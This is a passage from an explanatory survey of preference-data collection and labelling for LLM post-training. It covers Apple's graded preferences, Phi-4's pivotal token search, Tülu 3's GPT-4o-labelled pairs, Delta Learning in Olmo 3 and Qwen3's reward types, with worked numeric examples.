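Gunter and colleagues report that this loss worked better than the margin Meta used for Llama 2, but give no figures. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises both methods, along with Nvidia's weighting by strength, as heuristics with no mathematical model of how people choose a grade. Apple's researchers picked the four targets themselves. They could have estimated them by asking a second annotator to judge the same pairs. If the second annotator chose the same response in 60% of the "negligibly better" pairs, for example, 0.60 would be a natural target. Gunter and colleagues don't describe doing this.

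The eight separate grades enter the loss as an added term:

total loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the eight grading losses)

The reward model has one output for the preference score and four more that predict the annotators' grades. The loss for a grade is 0.22 if the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the grade the annotator chose, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The setting λ controls how much the grades count, but Apple does not give its value.

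The reward comes only from the preference output. The grades affect it indirectly, by changing the internal representation that all five outputs share. Nvidia's original HelpSteer2 reward model instead added the predicted ratings together to make the reward, so a lower correctness rating changed the total directly.

### A committee of models over successive rounds

Apple collected its comparisons in batches. For each batch, it assembled a "model committee" from the best models of earlier rounds and its latest promising models, which were trained by different methods, including SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning. Annotators compared responses from the committee, and Apple used the new labels to update the reward model. It then trained another set of models and formed the next committee. Gunter and colleagues do not give the number of rounds.

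Meta also gave Llama 3's annotators responses from several models. Apple mixed training methods because it found they had different strengths. DPO and reinforcement learning, which train on poor responses as well as good ones, were better at improving reasoning such as maths, while rejection sampling was more effective for instruction following and writing.

The committee also supplied training responses for the final models. Apple sampled several responses to each prompt from each member and used the reward model, instead of annotators, to choose the best one, as Meta did in its rejection sampling for Llama 3. Choosing separately for each prompt means that a model that is weaker on average can still contribute where it does better, for example if it writes better poems. The final on-device model was trained on more than a million responses selected from the committee.

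Apple's reinforcement learning algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others. If three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the third gets 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and the first gets 1 − 4 = −3. As in the Bradley–Terry loss, only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter.

Adversarial examples and examples on safety or sensitive topics made up over 10% of the training data. They included preference ratings and responses that annotators had rewritten. Apple worked with unnamed "trusted vendors" to curate them. The people who tested its summaries of emails, messages and notifications were full-time Apple employees with a bachelor's degree in a writing-related subject, and they had to pass training and maintain high scores on internal quality checks. Gunter and colleagues do not give similar details about the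 annotators who made the preference labels.

### Apple's measure of disagreement in 2025

In its next report, Apple (2025) kept the preference loss and separate grades but added comparisons of responses about images. It describes the preference data as a "large volume" without giving a count. The reward model scored responses to general prompts, while automatic rules checked answers to maths problems and to science questions with images. Apple's training system could also take rewards from an LLM judge, but the report's list of prompts and rewards for this stage doesn't include one.

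Apple checked a random sample of the preference data and found that annotators' preferences differed for about 20–30% of it. If that means they agreed on the other 70–80%, agreement was close to the 73% and 77% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. The comparison is rough because Apple does not say how many people judged each pair, or whether it counts two people as disagreeing if they chose the same response but rated the strength of their preference differently.

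The disputed prompts were usually subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple therefore built a second reward model, used only to select prompts for reinforcement learning. It predicted how consistent human judgements would be, for instance whether people's preferences would match a ranking of the responses by predicted helpfulness. Within each group of prompts with similar meanings, Apple chose those with the highest predicted consistency. This should preserve a wider range of topics than taking the highest scores overall.

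The selected set improved results by 4% on Arena Hard and 7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with an earlier set of text prompts. People's overall satisfaction rose by only 1.3–2.0%, depending on the locale. Because the method favours prompts on which people agree, the model may get less practice with requests where taste matters most. Nvidia removed disputed labels earlier in the process, before it trained its reward models.

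In human tests of Apple's multilingual training, the model after RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 it lost to the SFT version. Apple used 80% English and 20% multilingual data in both SFT and RLHF.

For tasks that use tools, annotators could return to any step, correct a mistake and let the model continue from there. This produced a tree, with the corrected path as its trunk and the abandoned attempts as branches. Apple describes the corrected path as SFT data and does not mention using the branches for preference training, although a mistake and its correction could form a preference pair.

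### Apple's 2026 models and Google

Apple trained the models in its 2024 and 2025 reports on Google's processors, and it relies on Google more for the third generation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes these 2026 models as the product of a collaboration with Google. According to iGeeksBlog's *Apple foundation models explained*, Apple now uses five models. Two run on its devices, two on its own cloud system and one on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud.

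If Apple started from Google's models or trained on responses they generated, Apple's models could reflect the preferences of Google's annotators and critic models. The two earlier reports can't show whose preferences shaped the new generation.

### Phi-4 and pivotal token search

Microsoft's Phi models are small and trained heavily on synthetic data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the earlier Phi models largely learned to reproduce the abilities of GPT-4. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and almost the same architecture as Phi-3, but Microsoft changed the data and the preference training. It trained the model with SFT on responses that a language model had selected, then with two rounds of DPO.

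The first round used a new method, pivotal token search, to address a weakness of DPO on whole responses. A correct solution can include a poor step that the model happened to recover from, and DPO would reinforce that step along with the rest. Abdin and colleagues show a maths solution by GPT-4o in which one token sharply reduced the chance of success. GPT-4o gave this token a probability of only 0.12, so training on the whole solution would have strongly increased its probability.

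Pivotal token search finds the tokens that change the chance of a correct answer. To estimate that chance partway through a solution, the developer has the model finish it many times and checks each result against a known answer or a set of tests. The search repeatedly splits the solution in two, ignoring any segment in which the chance changes by less than a set threshold.

Take a correct solution with just eight tokens and a threshold of 0.2:

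| Segment | Chance of success before | Chance after | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Split |
| Tokens 1–4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Ignore |
| Tokens 5–8 | 0.45 | 1.00 | Split |
| Tokens 5–6 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Split |
| Token 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Ignore |
| Token 6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Keep as pivotal |
| Tokens 7–8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Ignore |

Suppose token 6 is "cross", the start of "cross-multiply", and that in other attempts the model wrote "multiply" there and its chance of success fell to 0.20. The developer can build a preference pair in which the prompt is the question plus the first five tokens, the chosen response is "cross" and the rejected response is "multiply". Because each response is a single token, DPO trains the model on that choice alone.

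The rejected token is not necessarily a mistake. In a similar example from Abdin and colleagues, both methods of solving an equation were valid, but the model was more reliable with one. Training on these pairs therefore steers Phi-4 toward the method that works best for it, though a person might well prefer the other.

The search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance by 0.4 and the next lowers it by 0.4, a segment containing both shows no change, so the search skips it. Microsoft used only questions that the model answered correctly 20–80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard.

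The first round had about 250,000 pairs, just over half of them from multiple-choice questions. The rest came from maths and code, except for 3,000 pairs in a category for safety and "unknown" data. For the maths, code and multiple-choice pairs, automatic checks could determine which token was better, so no annotator or LLM judge had to compare them.

### The 850,000 pairs of the second round

The second round used about 850,000 pairs of full responses. Microsoft took prompts mainly from public datasets and generated responses with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4. GPT-4o then scored each response for accuracy, style and detail. Microsoft decided some pairs by accuracy alone and others by the average of the three scores.

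These rules can give different results. If response A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for each of the other two qualities, and response B scores 4 on all three, A wins on accuracy but loses on the average, 3 to 4. Microsoft's breakdown has 532,000 pairs under accuracy, twice the 266,000 under the overall score. GPT-4o also scored its own responses and could have favoured answers in its own style.

Microsoft tested the two rounds separately and together:

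| Benchmark | After SFT | First round only | Second round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Arena Hard (difficult user prompts) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The pivotal tokens account for nearly all of the gain in maths. GPT-4o's labels helped more on Arena Hard, but a GPT-4 model also judges that benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the two models share. The score on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, fell after either round. The second round used alone also lowered the DROP score by 11 points, although Abdin and colleagues think this benchmark's scoring does not accurately reflect the model's ability.

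Human preference labels had a small direct role in safety training. Microsoft used existing datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, including BeaverTails, a public collection of human preferences. In the two DPO rounds, the categories that include safety data contain 46,842 pairs, or about 4% of the total. Those categories probably also include synthetic examples, so the share with human labels is probably lower. People may have had a larger indirect influence through GPT-4o, whose judgements probably reflect human preferences that OpenAI collected.

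### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon trained its first Nova models with SFT, built a reward model from human preference data, and then used methods such as DPO and PPO. Amazon's description omits the amount of data and who provided it.

Amazon answered a questionnaire about Nova Premier, then its flagship model, for a transparency index. It was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports, while Apple and Microsoft are not among the 13 companies covered (Stanford CRFM, 2025). In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon names three uses of human data: reward modelling, RLHF and red teaming, in which experts look for vulnerabilities. It lists DPO under reward modelling, although DPO does not need a separate reward model. It is therefore unclear how much of Nova Premier's preference training used a reward model's scores and how much used preference pairs directly.

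Stanford's assessors gave Amazon no points for disclosing the sources of its human data, the instructions it gives annotators, or annotators' pay, location and protections. On the instructions, Amazon says only that it creates guidelines to train annotators. The synthetic data it describes is for automated red teaming, so its answers do not show whether it also used AI feedback to produce preference labels.

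Amazon does not train its models on prompts and responses from Bedrock, its service for businesses. It keeps conversations from its public Nova website to improve its services, including AI models, but does not say whether it turns them into preference data.

Amazon's December 2025 report on the four Nova 2 models covers benchmarks, speed and safety tests but not preference training. Amazon used human red teamers' findings to refine the models before release, and also had people judge the models' output. To test the voice model Nova 2 Sonic, an outside vendor's annotators heard two versions of the same conversation in random order, without knowing which model had produced each reply. Amazon publishes the instruction they received: "Please rate which of the two responses you prefer." They were told to ignore the length of the pause before the reply and could add a comment.

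Against OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, Nova's masculine voices won 68.4% of the time in Spanish but only 26.3% in Portuguese, counting ties as half a win. Nova uses different voices in each language, so the gap may come from the voices rather than listeners' tastes. Because results can vary this much by language, an overall preference rate or a set of labels is hard to interpret without knowing which languages it covers.

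Other Nova 2 documents also cover evaluation or broad categories of data. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, writes in its service card for Nova 2 Lite that the model is "effective" if a skilled human evaluator finds that its text meets four conditions, including coherence and consistency with the facts in the prompt. According to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), Amazon also has a public summary of the model's training data, last updated in July 2026.

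### Human grades and model labels compared

| Item | Apple, 2024 and 2025 | Microsoft's Phi-4, 2024 | Amazon's Nova models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | Not given | About 250,000 and 850,000 in two rounds | Not given |
| Source of the labels | Annotators | Automatic checks and GPT-4o, plus existing datasets for safety | People; any use of AI labels not described |
| Vendors | Mentioned for safety data but not named | None named | Not given for training data |
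| Pay and location of annotators | Not given | Not relevant to most pairs | Not disclosed |
| Criteria | Choice, strength and four grades per response | Three scores per response, with the judge's prompt | Guidelines exist but are not public |
| Agreement | Preferences differ for 20–30% of the data | Not given for GPT-4o | Not given |

Apple's annotators compared two responses and recorded how sure they were of their preference, and the reward model's loss function preserved some of that uncertainty. For Phi-4, Microsoft had GPT-4o score responses, then used the scores to label one response the winner and another the loser. Standard DPO treats narrow and wide wins the same, so it discards the information about preference strength in GPT-4o's scores.

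Microsoft's labels are easier for outsiders to examine than Apple's because Abdin and colleagues include the prompt they gave GPT-4o. Another developer with the same model could apply the same criteria to new responses. Apple would have to publish its full annotation guidelines and training materials to offer something similar, and annotators could still interpret them differently.

Apple measured how often people disagreed about its data. Microsoft could run a similar check for Phi-4 by having people judge a sample of the 850,000 pairs and comparing their choices with GPT-4o's. Without that check, readers can repeat the labelling but can't tell how closely GPT-4o's labels match human preferences.

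## Tülu 3 and OLMo publish preference data labelled by AI

Microsoft used GPT-4o to score responses for Phi-4 and published the scoring prompt. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, also used GPT-4o to judge responses for its Tülu 3 models, released in November 2024. Ai2 published the preference pairs, along with the prompts, the training code and a copy of the model from each stage of training. It adapted the method used to build UltraFeedback, an earlier dataset labelled by GPT-4.

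### GPT-4 as the annotator in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to provide a large preference dataset without the cost of human annotation. For each of 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, they collected responses from four models picked at random from a pool of 17. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would not be consistently tied to good or bad answers.

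GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four responses at once and asked it to explain its ratings. The dataset has 340,025 pairs out of a possible 383,802 (six per instruction), and the missing ones are probably ties.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the team had three students judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. The students could declare a tie, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority view 68.6% of the time. It did less well on reasoning tasks, where it declared fewer ties than the students did and ruled against the team's own model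 more often. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the students' verdicts.

Cui and colleagues also trained reward models and tested them on four sets of human preferences. A model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time on average. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on tests from those same three datasets, and accuracy on the fourth only went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of annotators liked, which did not carry over to a new group.

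### From a prompt to a pair in Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 updated this method. Ai2 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It used the preference pairs in the DPO stage.

Ai2 selected a mix of prompts it had already used for SFT, unused prompts from the same sources, and new prompts. For most prompts, it drew four models at random from a pool of 22, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and had each write a response. For a smaller set of prompts, one response was on-policy, meaning that it came from Tülu's own SFT model. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 on the four qualities used in UltraFeedback, and Ai2 averaged the four scores.

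Suppose GPT-4o gives these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.50 |

A has the highest mean, so it becomes the chosen response, although B is more truthful. Ai2 picks the rejected response at random from those with a lower mean, so B, C and D each have a one in three chance. The data records A's quarter-point lead over B in the same way as its two-point lead over D. Ai2 uses one pair per prompt and leaves out the other five possible comparisons.

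GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the 22 models, so it sometimes scored its own responses, as it did for Phi-4.

Ai2 trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that divides each response's change in log-probability by its length. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The responses' total log-probabilities rise by 20 and 5, so with β at 0.1 the ordinary DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the increase per token was the same for both. In the length-normalised version, both changes are 0.05, so the loss stays at 0.69. In Ai2's tests, only this version improved on the SFT model's average score.

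### The 354,192 pairs

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, with one response from Tülu's SFT model | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
| SFT prompts, with responses only from other models | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier SFT prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat prompts used in SFT | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
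| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback, after cleaning | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
| Persona prompts with constraints | 19,890 | Yes | No |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A constraint is a requirement that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Ai2 created the persona prompts by having GPT-4o write requests that a person fitting a given description might make.

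The persona pairs did not need a judge, because GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to drop one constraint and the response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected one. For example, if the original prompt asks for three paragraphs and the rewritten one doesn't, the response to the rewritten prompt might have five, which would be wrong for the original. These pairs make up about 7% of the data for the 8-billion-parameter model.

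Preference training accounted for most of the improvement after SFT. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 72.6 to 76.2 after DPO and did not change in the final reinforcement learning stage. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, almost doubled from 26.3 to 49.6. Its safety score fell from 94.4 to 89.0, and the smaller model's also fell, possibly because none of GPT-4o's four criteria concerns safety. Correctly refusing a dangerous request can still score badly for following instructions.

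### What made the pairs more useful

Ai2 tested several of its choices separately, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding pairs with new prompts improved the results. But when the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up more of the existing responses to the same prompts, the average score hardly changed, and scores on some tests fell slightly.

In one test, prompts the model had not seen in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones. With WildChat, however, reused prompts alone gave a higher average score than reused and unused prompts together. Including responses from Tülu's own SFT model also helped, which fits the research into on-policy data that Lambert cites in the textbook.

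The choice of judge made little difference. Ai2 had five models label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels:

| Judge | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

Repeating SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds moved its average score by up to 0.3 points, and the gaps between neighbouring judges are no larger than that. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was convenient, cheap and fast. All five judges came from OpenAI or Meta. The test had no human labels, so it can't show how they would have compared.

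Ai2 made over 66,000 further pairs from prompts with constraints and used a program to check whether each chosen response, the one with the highest mean score, met them. Only about 26,000 did, so roughly 60% of the chosen responses broke a constraint. Adding the pairs that passed raised the score for following constraints by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so Ai2 kept the unverified version.

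### Regenerated versions of human-labelled datasets

In another test, Ai2 ran the prompts from three existing datasets through its own pipeline. The datasets were UltraFeedback, Nvidia's human-rated HelpSteer2, and MultiPref, which comes from a study of when to use human or AI labels. Models trained on the regenerated versions did better than models trained on the originals.

Ai2 replaced the responses as well as the labels, so the gain does not show that GPT-4o labels preferences better than human annotators. Better responses alone could explain it. UltraFeedback also improved, and its original labels came from GPT-4, so that gain did not come from replacing people. Ai2 could have isolated the labeller's effect by having GPT-4o relabel the original HelpSteer2 responses, or by having human annotators label the regenerated ones.

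Tülu 3's responses were newer than UltraFeedback's and often came from stronger models. Training on Ai2's full set of pairs rather than UltraFeedback raised the smaller model's score by 1.8 points and the larger model's by 3.3. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than it.

### Delta Learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that weak responses make poor training data for SFT but often not for preference training. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even if it could already write something better than either.

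They first tested this with something easy to count. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The researchers trained copies of it on answers with fewer headings than that:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
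| DPO, with three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT trained the model to imitate the answers, so it used fewer headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it went far beyond any example in the data, turning nearly every word into a heading. This effect is useful when the developer wants to exaggerate the difference between the responses, but can do damage otherwise.

The researchers then applied the idea to Tülu 3. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the responses. They took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one in the same family, without having a judge compare them.

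| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various models | 63.0 |

The best of these sets did as well as the original data across 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for the original pairs cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per pair. Human labels for the same number of pairs would cost about $271,000 at a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's range. Delta Learning adds no labelling cost once the responses exist.

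The team also tested the effect of changing only the labels, a test missing from Ai2's regeneration experiment. It had GPT-4o label the same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses that the model-size rule had labelled, so neither set of labels came from people. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule's labels. Changing about a fifth of the labels therefore made little difference to the average, though results on AlpacaEval 2 did differ.

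### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. They write α for how closely a model's direction matches the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. The chosen labels come from a teacher with α_c, the rejected labels come from a weaker teacher with α_r, and the student starts at α₀. In sufficiently high dimensions and with suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if:

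(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × s > 0

Here s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Suppose α_c is 0.5, α_r is 0.3 and α₀ is 0.8. The teachers then classify about 67% and 60% of points correctly, and the student classifies 80% correctly. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can still improve if the second term is smaller. With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so s is usually close to zero.

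That last step is also the weak point in applying the result to chatbots, because two models from the same family may differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, such as the length or formatting of their responses.

The team made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse than the SFT model it started from. In both cases, training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, a side effect that Meta tried to prevent in Llama 3. The researchers suspect this does more harm when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then discourages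 good behaviour.

### OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

Tülu 3 depends on Meta's base models, whose training data are not public. Ai2 trains its OLMo models from scratch and releases the data for every stage. It made OLMo 2's preference data in almost the same way as Tülu 3's, using an LLM to judge responses from many models.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a change for the next generation of models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 used Delta Learning for the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For 200,000 prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. No judge compared the two, so each label records which model wrote a response, as in the first stage of POLAR, though Ai2 also assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

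Ai2 gives two reasons. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the Olmo model worse, so it had little left to gain from imitation. The older method also requires responses from a varied pool of models, and the full reasoning was available for few models at the time. Ai2 filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and references to other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones because a flawed response can still provide a useful contrast.

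| Benchmark | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, LLM judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 |

Both models improved at maths and programming, which developers don't usually expect from preference training. But they also got worse at following precise instructions, as Phi-4 did after its DPO rounds. The size rule gives no extra weight to a response that meets every constraint.

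Ai2 still used LLM judges. For the "Instruct" models, which answer directly, it combined Delta Learning pairs with pairs labelled by an LLM judge and found that the two complemented each other. In reinforcement learning, it then used automatic checks for maths, code and precise instructions, and had Qwen3 32B score general chat responses from 0 to 1. About a fifth of the 104,869 prompts used at this stage for the Think models were chat prompts.

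Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, comes from extending the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, so it builds on the same preference pairs. The longer run raised the IFEval score from 89.0 to 93.8 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1, back to its level after SFT.

### The October 2026 study of single pairs

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the method on Ai2's own open data. They took the preference prompts for the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, and replaced the original responses with responses from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. Training on the original judged data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs.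 Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse on average with single-pair data than with the judged data.

The explanation they offer is that the trained model learns to recognise the author of a response. Take any feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of headings. If the larger model uses it in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r, someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen response with accuracy:

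½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. More data does not help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models, one that often uses headings writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so headings become less informative.

Length was one such shortcut. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the judged data. The OLMo 2 model pairs had no such difference in length but still performed poorly. For one of these model pairs, a simple classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected maths answers using only formatting scored 83% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. For another pair of models, it scored 100%.

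The original data came from more models than the single-pair data and also used a judge. To separate these effects, Curci and colleagues used nine models without a judge and ranked the models by benchmark results. Three of the four models they trained did better with these data than with the single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The results were still well below those with the judged data, so variety among the models explains only part of the gap.

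These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also tried OLMo 2 prompts. Their single-pair data raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score from 50.0 to 55.0, while the original data raised it to 54.8. The two teams trained models of different sizes and used different benchmarks. Curci and colleagues also used pairs from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, whereas Geng and colleagues got their best results from Qwen 2.5. Some pairs may differ mainly in quality and others mainly in style.

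The study includes the two models that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, but with their reasoning switched off. The largest model trained in the study was also smaller than the larger Olmo 3 model. The study therefore does not overturn Ai2's results, but it is a good reason to check any single-pair dataset for length and formatting before training on it.

### What the full release lets others check

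Curci and colleagues, who work at two Italian companies and the University of Trento, could run this study without Ai2's help because Ai2 had published the prompts, the preference pairs and the model as it was just before preference training. A developer that publishes only its finished model provides none of these.

Outsiders could pay three annotators to each judge 1,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs and estimate how often people agree with GPT-4o, to within about three percentage points. This would cost about $3,000 at a dollar per label. They can also search the pairs for test questions, as Lambert and colleagues did with other groups' public datasets. One of those datasets overlapped with 71% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

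Ai2 published its instructions to GPT-4o, but OpenAI controls the model. If OpenAI withdrew the version Ai2 used, nobody could repeat the labelling exactly. Ai2 also can't release the human preferences that helped train GPT-4o.

### The human choices that remain

Many of the prompts came from people, including WildChat users, volunteers on the OpenAssistant project, and paid writers who produced the No Robots dataset. Ai2's staff reviewed each public dataset and rejected some for legal reasons. They left HelpSteer2 out of the final mix because many of its prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users had not agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations. Even the synthetic prompts with constraints started from 33 examples that Ai2's researchers wrote by hand.

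People also decided what counts as a good answer. The criteria given to GPT-4o, which Ai2 adapted from UltraFeedback, set the honesty score at 5 for a correct and confident answer, 4 for a correct but hesitant one, 3 for "I don't know", and 1 for a confident answer that is entirely wrong. Someone who cared more about caution might have ordered these differently. People also chose to average the four scores, which lets an answer's helpfulness offset a small factual error, as it did for response A in the example above.

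Delta Learning removes the scoring criteria, but a person still picks the two models and decides that the larger one's answers are the better ones. Ai2 then chose among versions of Olmo 3 partly by benchmark scores and partly by what it calls "vibe tests", in which staff asked the model questions and judged the answers themselves.

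## Qwen and DeepSeek move from collected preferences to model judgements

The Chinese company Alibaba developed the two Qwen3 models whose responses Ai2 paired for Olmo 3 Think. Alibaba trained Qwen3 partly on human preferences. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, relied more on AI feedback. In January 2025, it used its own model to produce the labels for one of R1's reward models, and in 2026 it used no conventional reward models for V4.

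### Three kinds of reward in Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Alibaba put the two largest through four stages of post-training. It fine-tuned them on long written reasoning, used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and then fine-tuned them again so they could answer with or without written reasoning. The last stage, "general" reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

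This last stage used human preference data for one of its three kinds of reward:

| Reward | How Alibaba produces it | A task it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program checks the response | A summary in exactly three bullet points |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against the reference | An explanation of why the sky is blue |
| Reward model without a reference answer | A model trained on human preference data scores the response | A speech for a friend's wedding |

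An LLM judge is more flexible than a program. If the reference answer is "half", a strict program might reject "50%", but a judge would probably accept it. Using a judge requires no preference labels, though a good answer can get a lower score for differing from the reference, as happened with POLAR.

Alibaba uses the reward model for a broader range of prompts, aiming to make the models more helpful and engaging. It does not report how many comparisons people made, who those people were, what instructions they followed, or how many tasks used each reward. The human labels would matter much more if the reward model scored 15 of the roughly 20 kinds of task than if it scored two.

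The five qualities that Nvidia's annotators rated for HelpSteer3 do not include engagement. It is unclear from the description of the reward whether Alibaba asked its annotators to consider engagement. This matters because people may enjoy an engaging answer without finding it more accurate or useful.

Without written reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model scored 96.1 on Arena Hard, which uses an LLM judge, compared with 81.2 for Qwen2.5 72B. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, Qwen3 scored 83.2 and Qwen2.5 scored 84.1. The two models differ in size and in much of their training, so the preference reward may not explain either result. But Phi-4 and Olmo 3 showed the same pattern of a large gain with an LLM judge and none on IFEval.

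Annotators also helped prepare the reasoning data. When QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, repeatedly failed to solve a problem, they assessed the accuracy of its responses by hand. Alibaba used automatically generated checklists to check the quality of its SFT data for answers without written reasoning.

### How Qwen3's preferences reach other models

Alibaba trained its six smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the larger ones. The smaller models first learned from the larger models' responses. They then generated their own responses and learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token. They could therefore learn human preferences without any preference training of their own.

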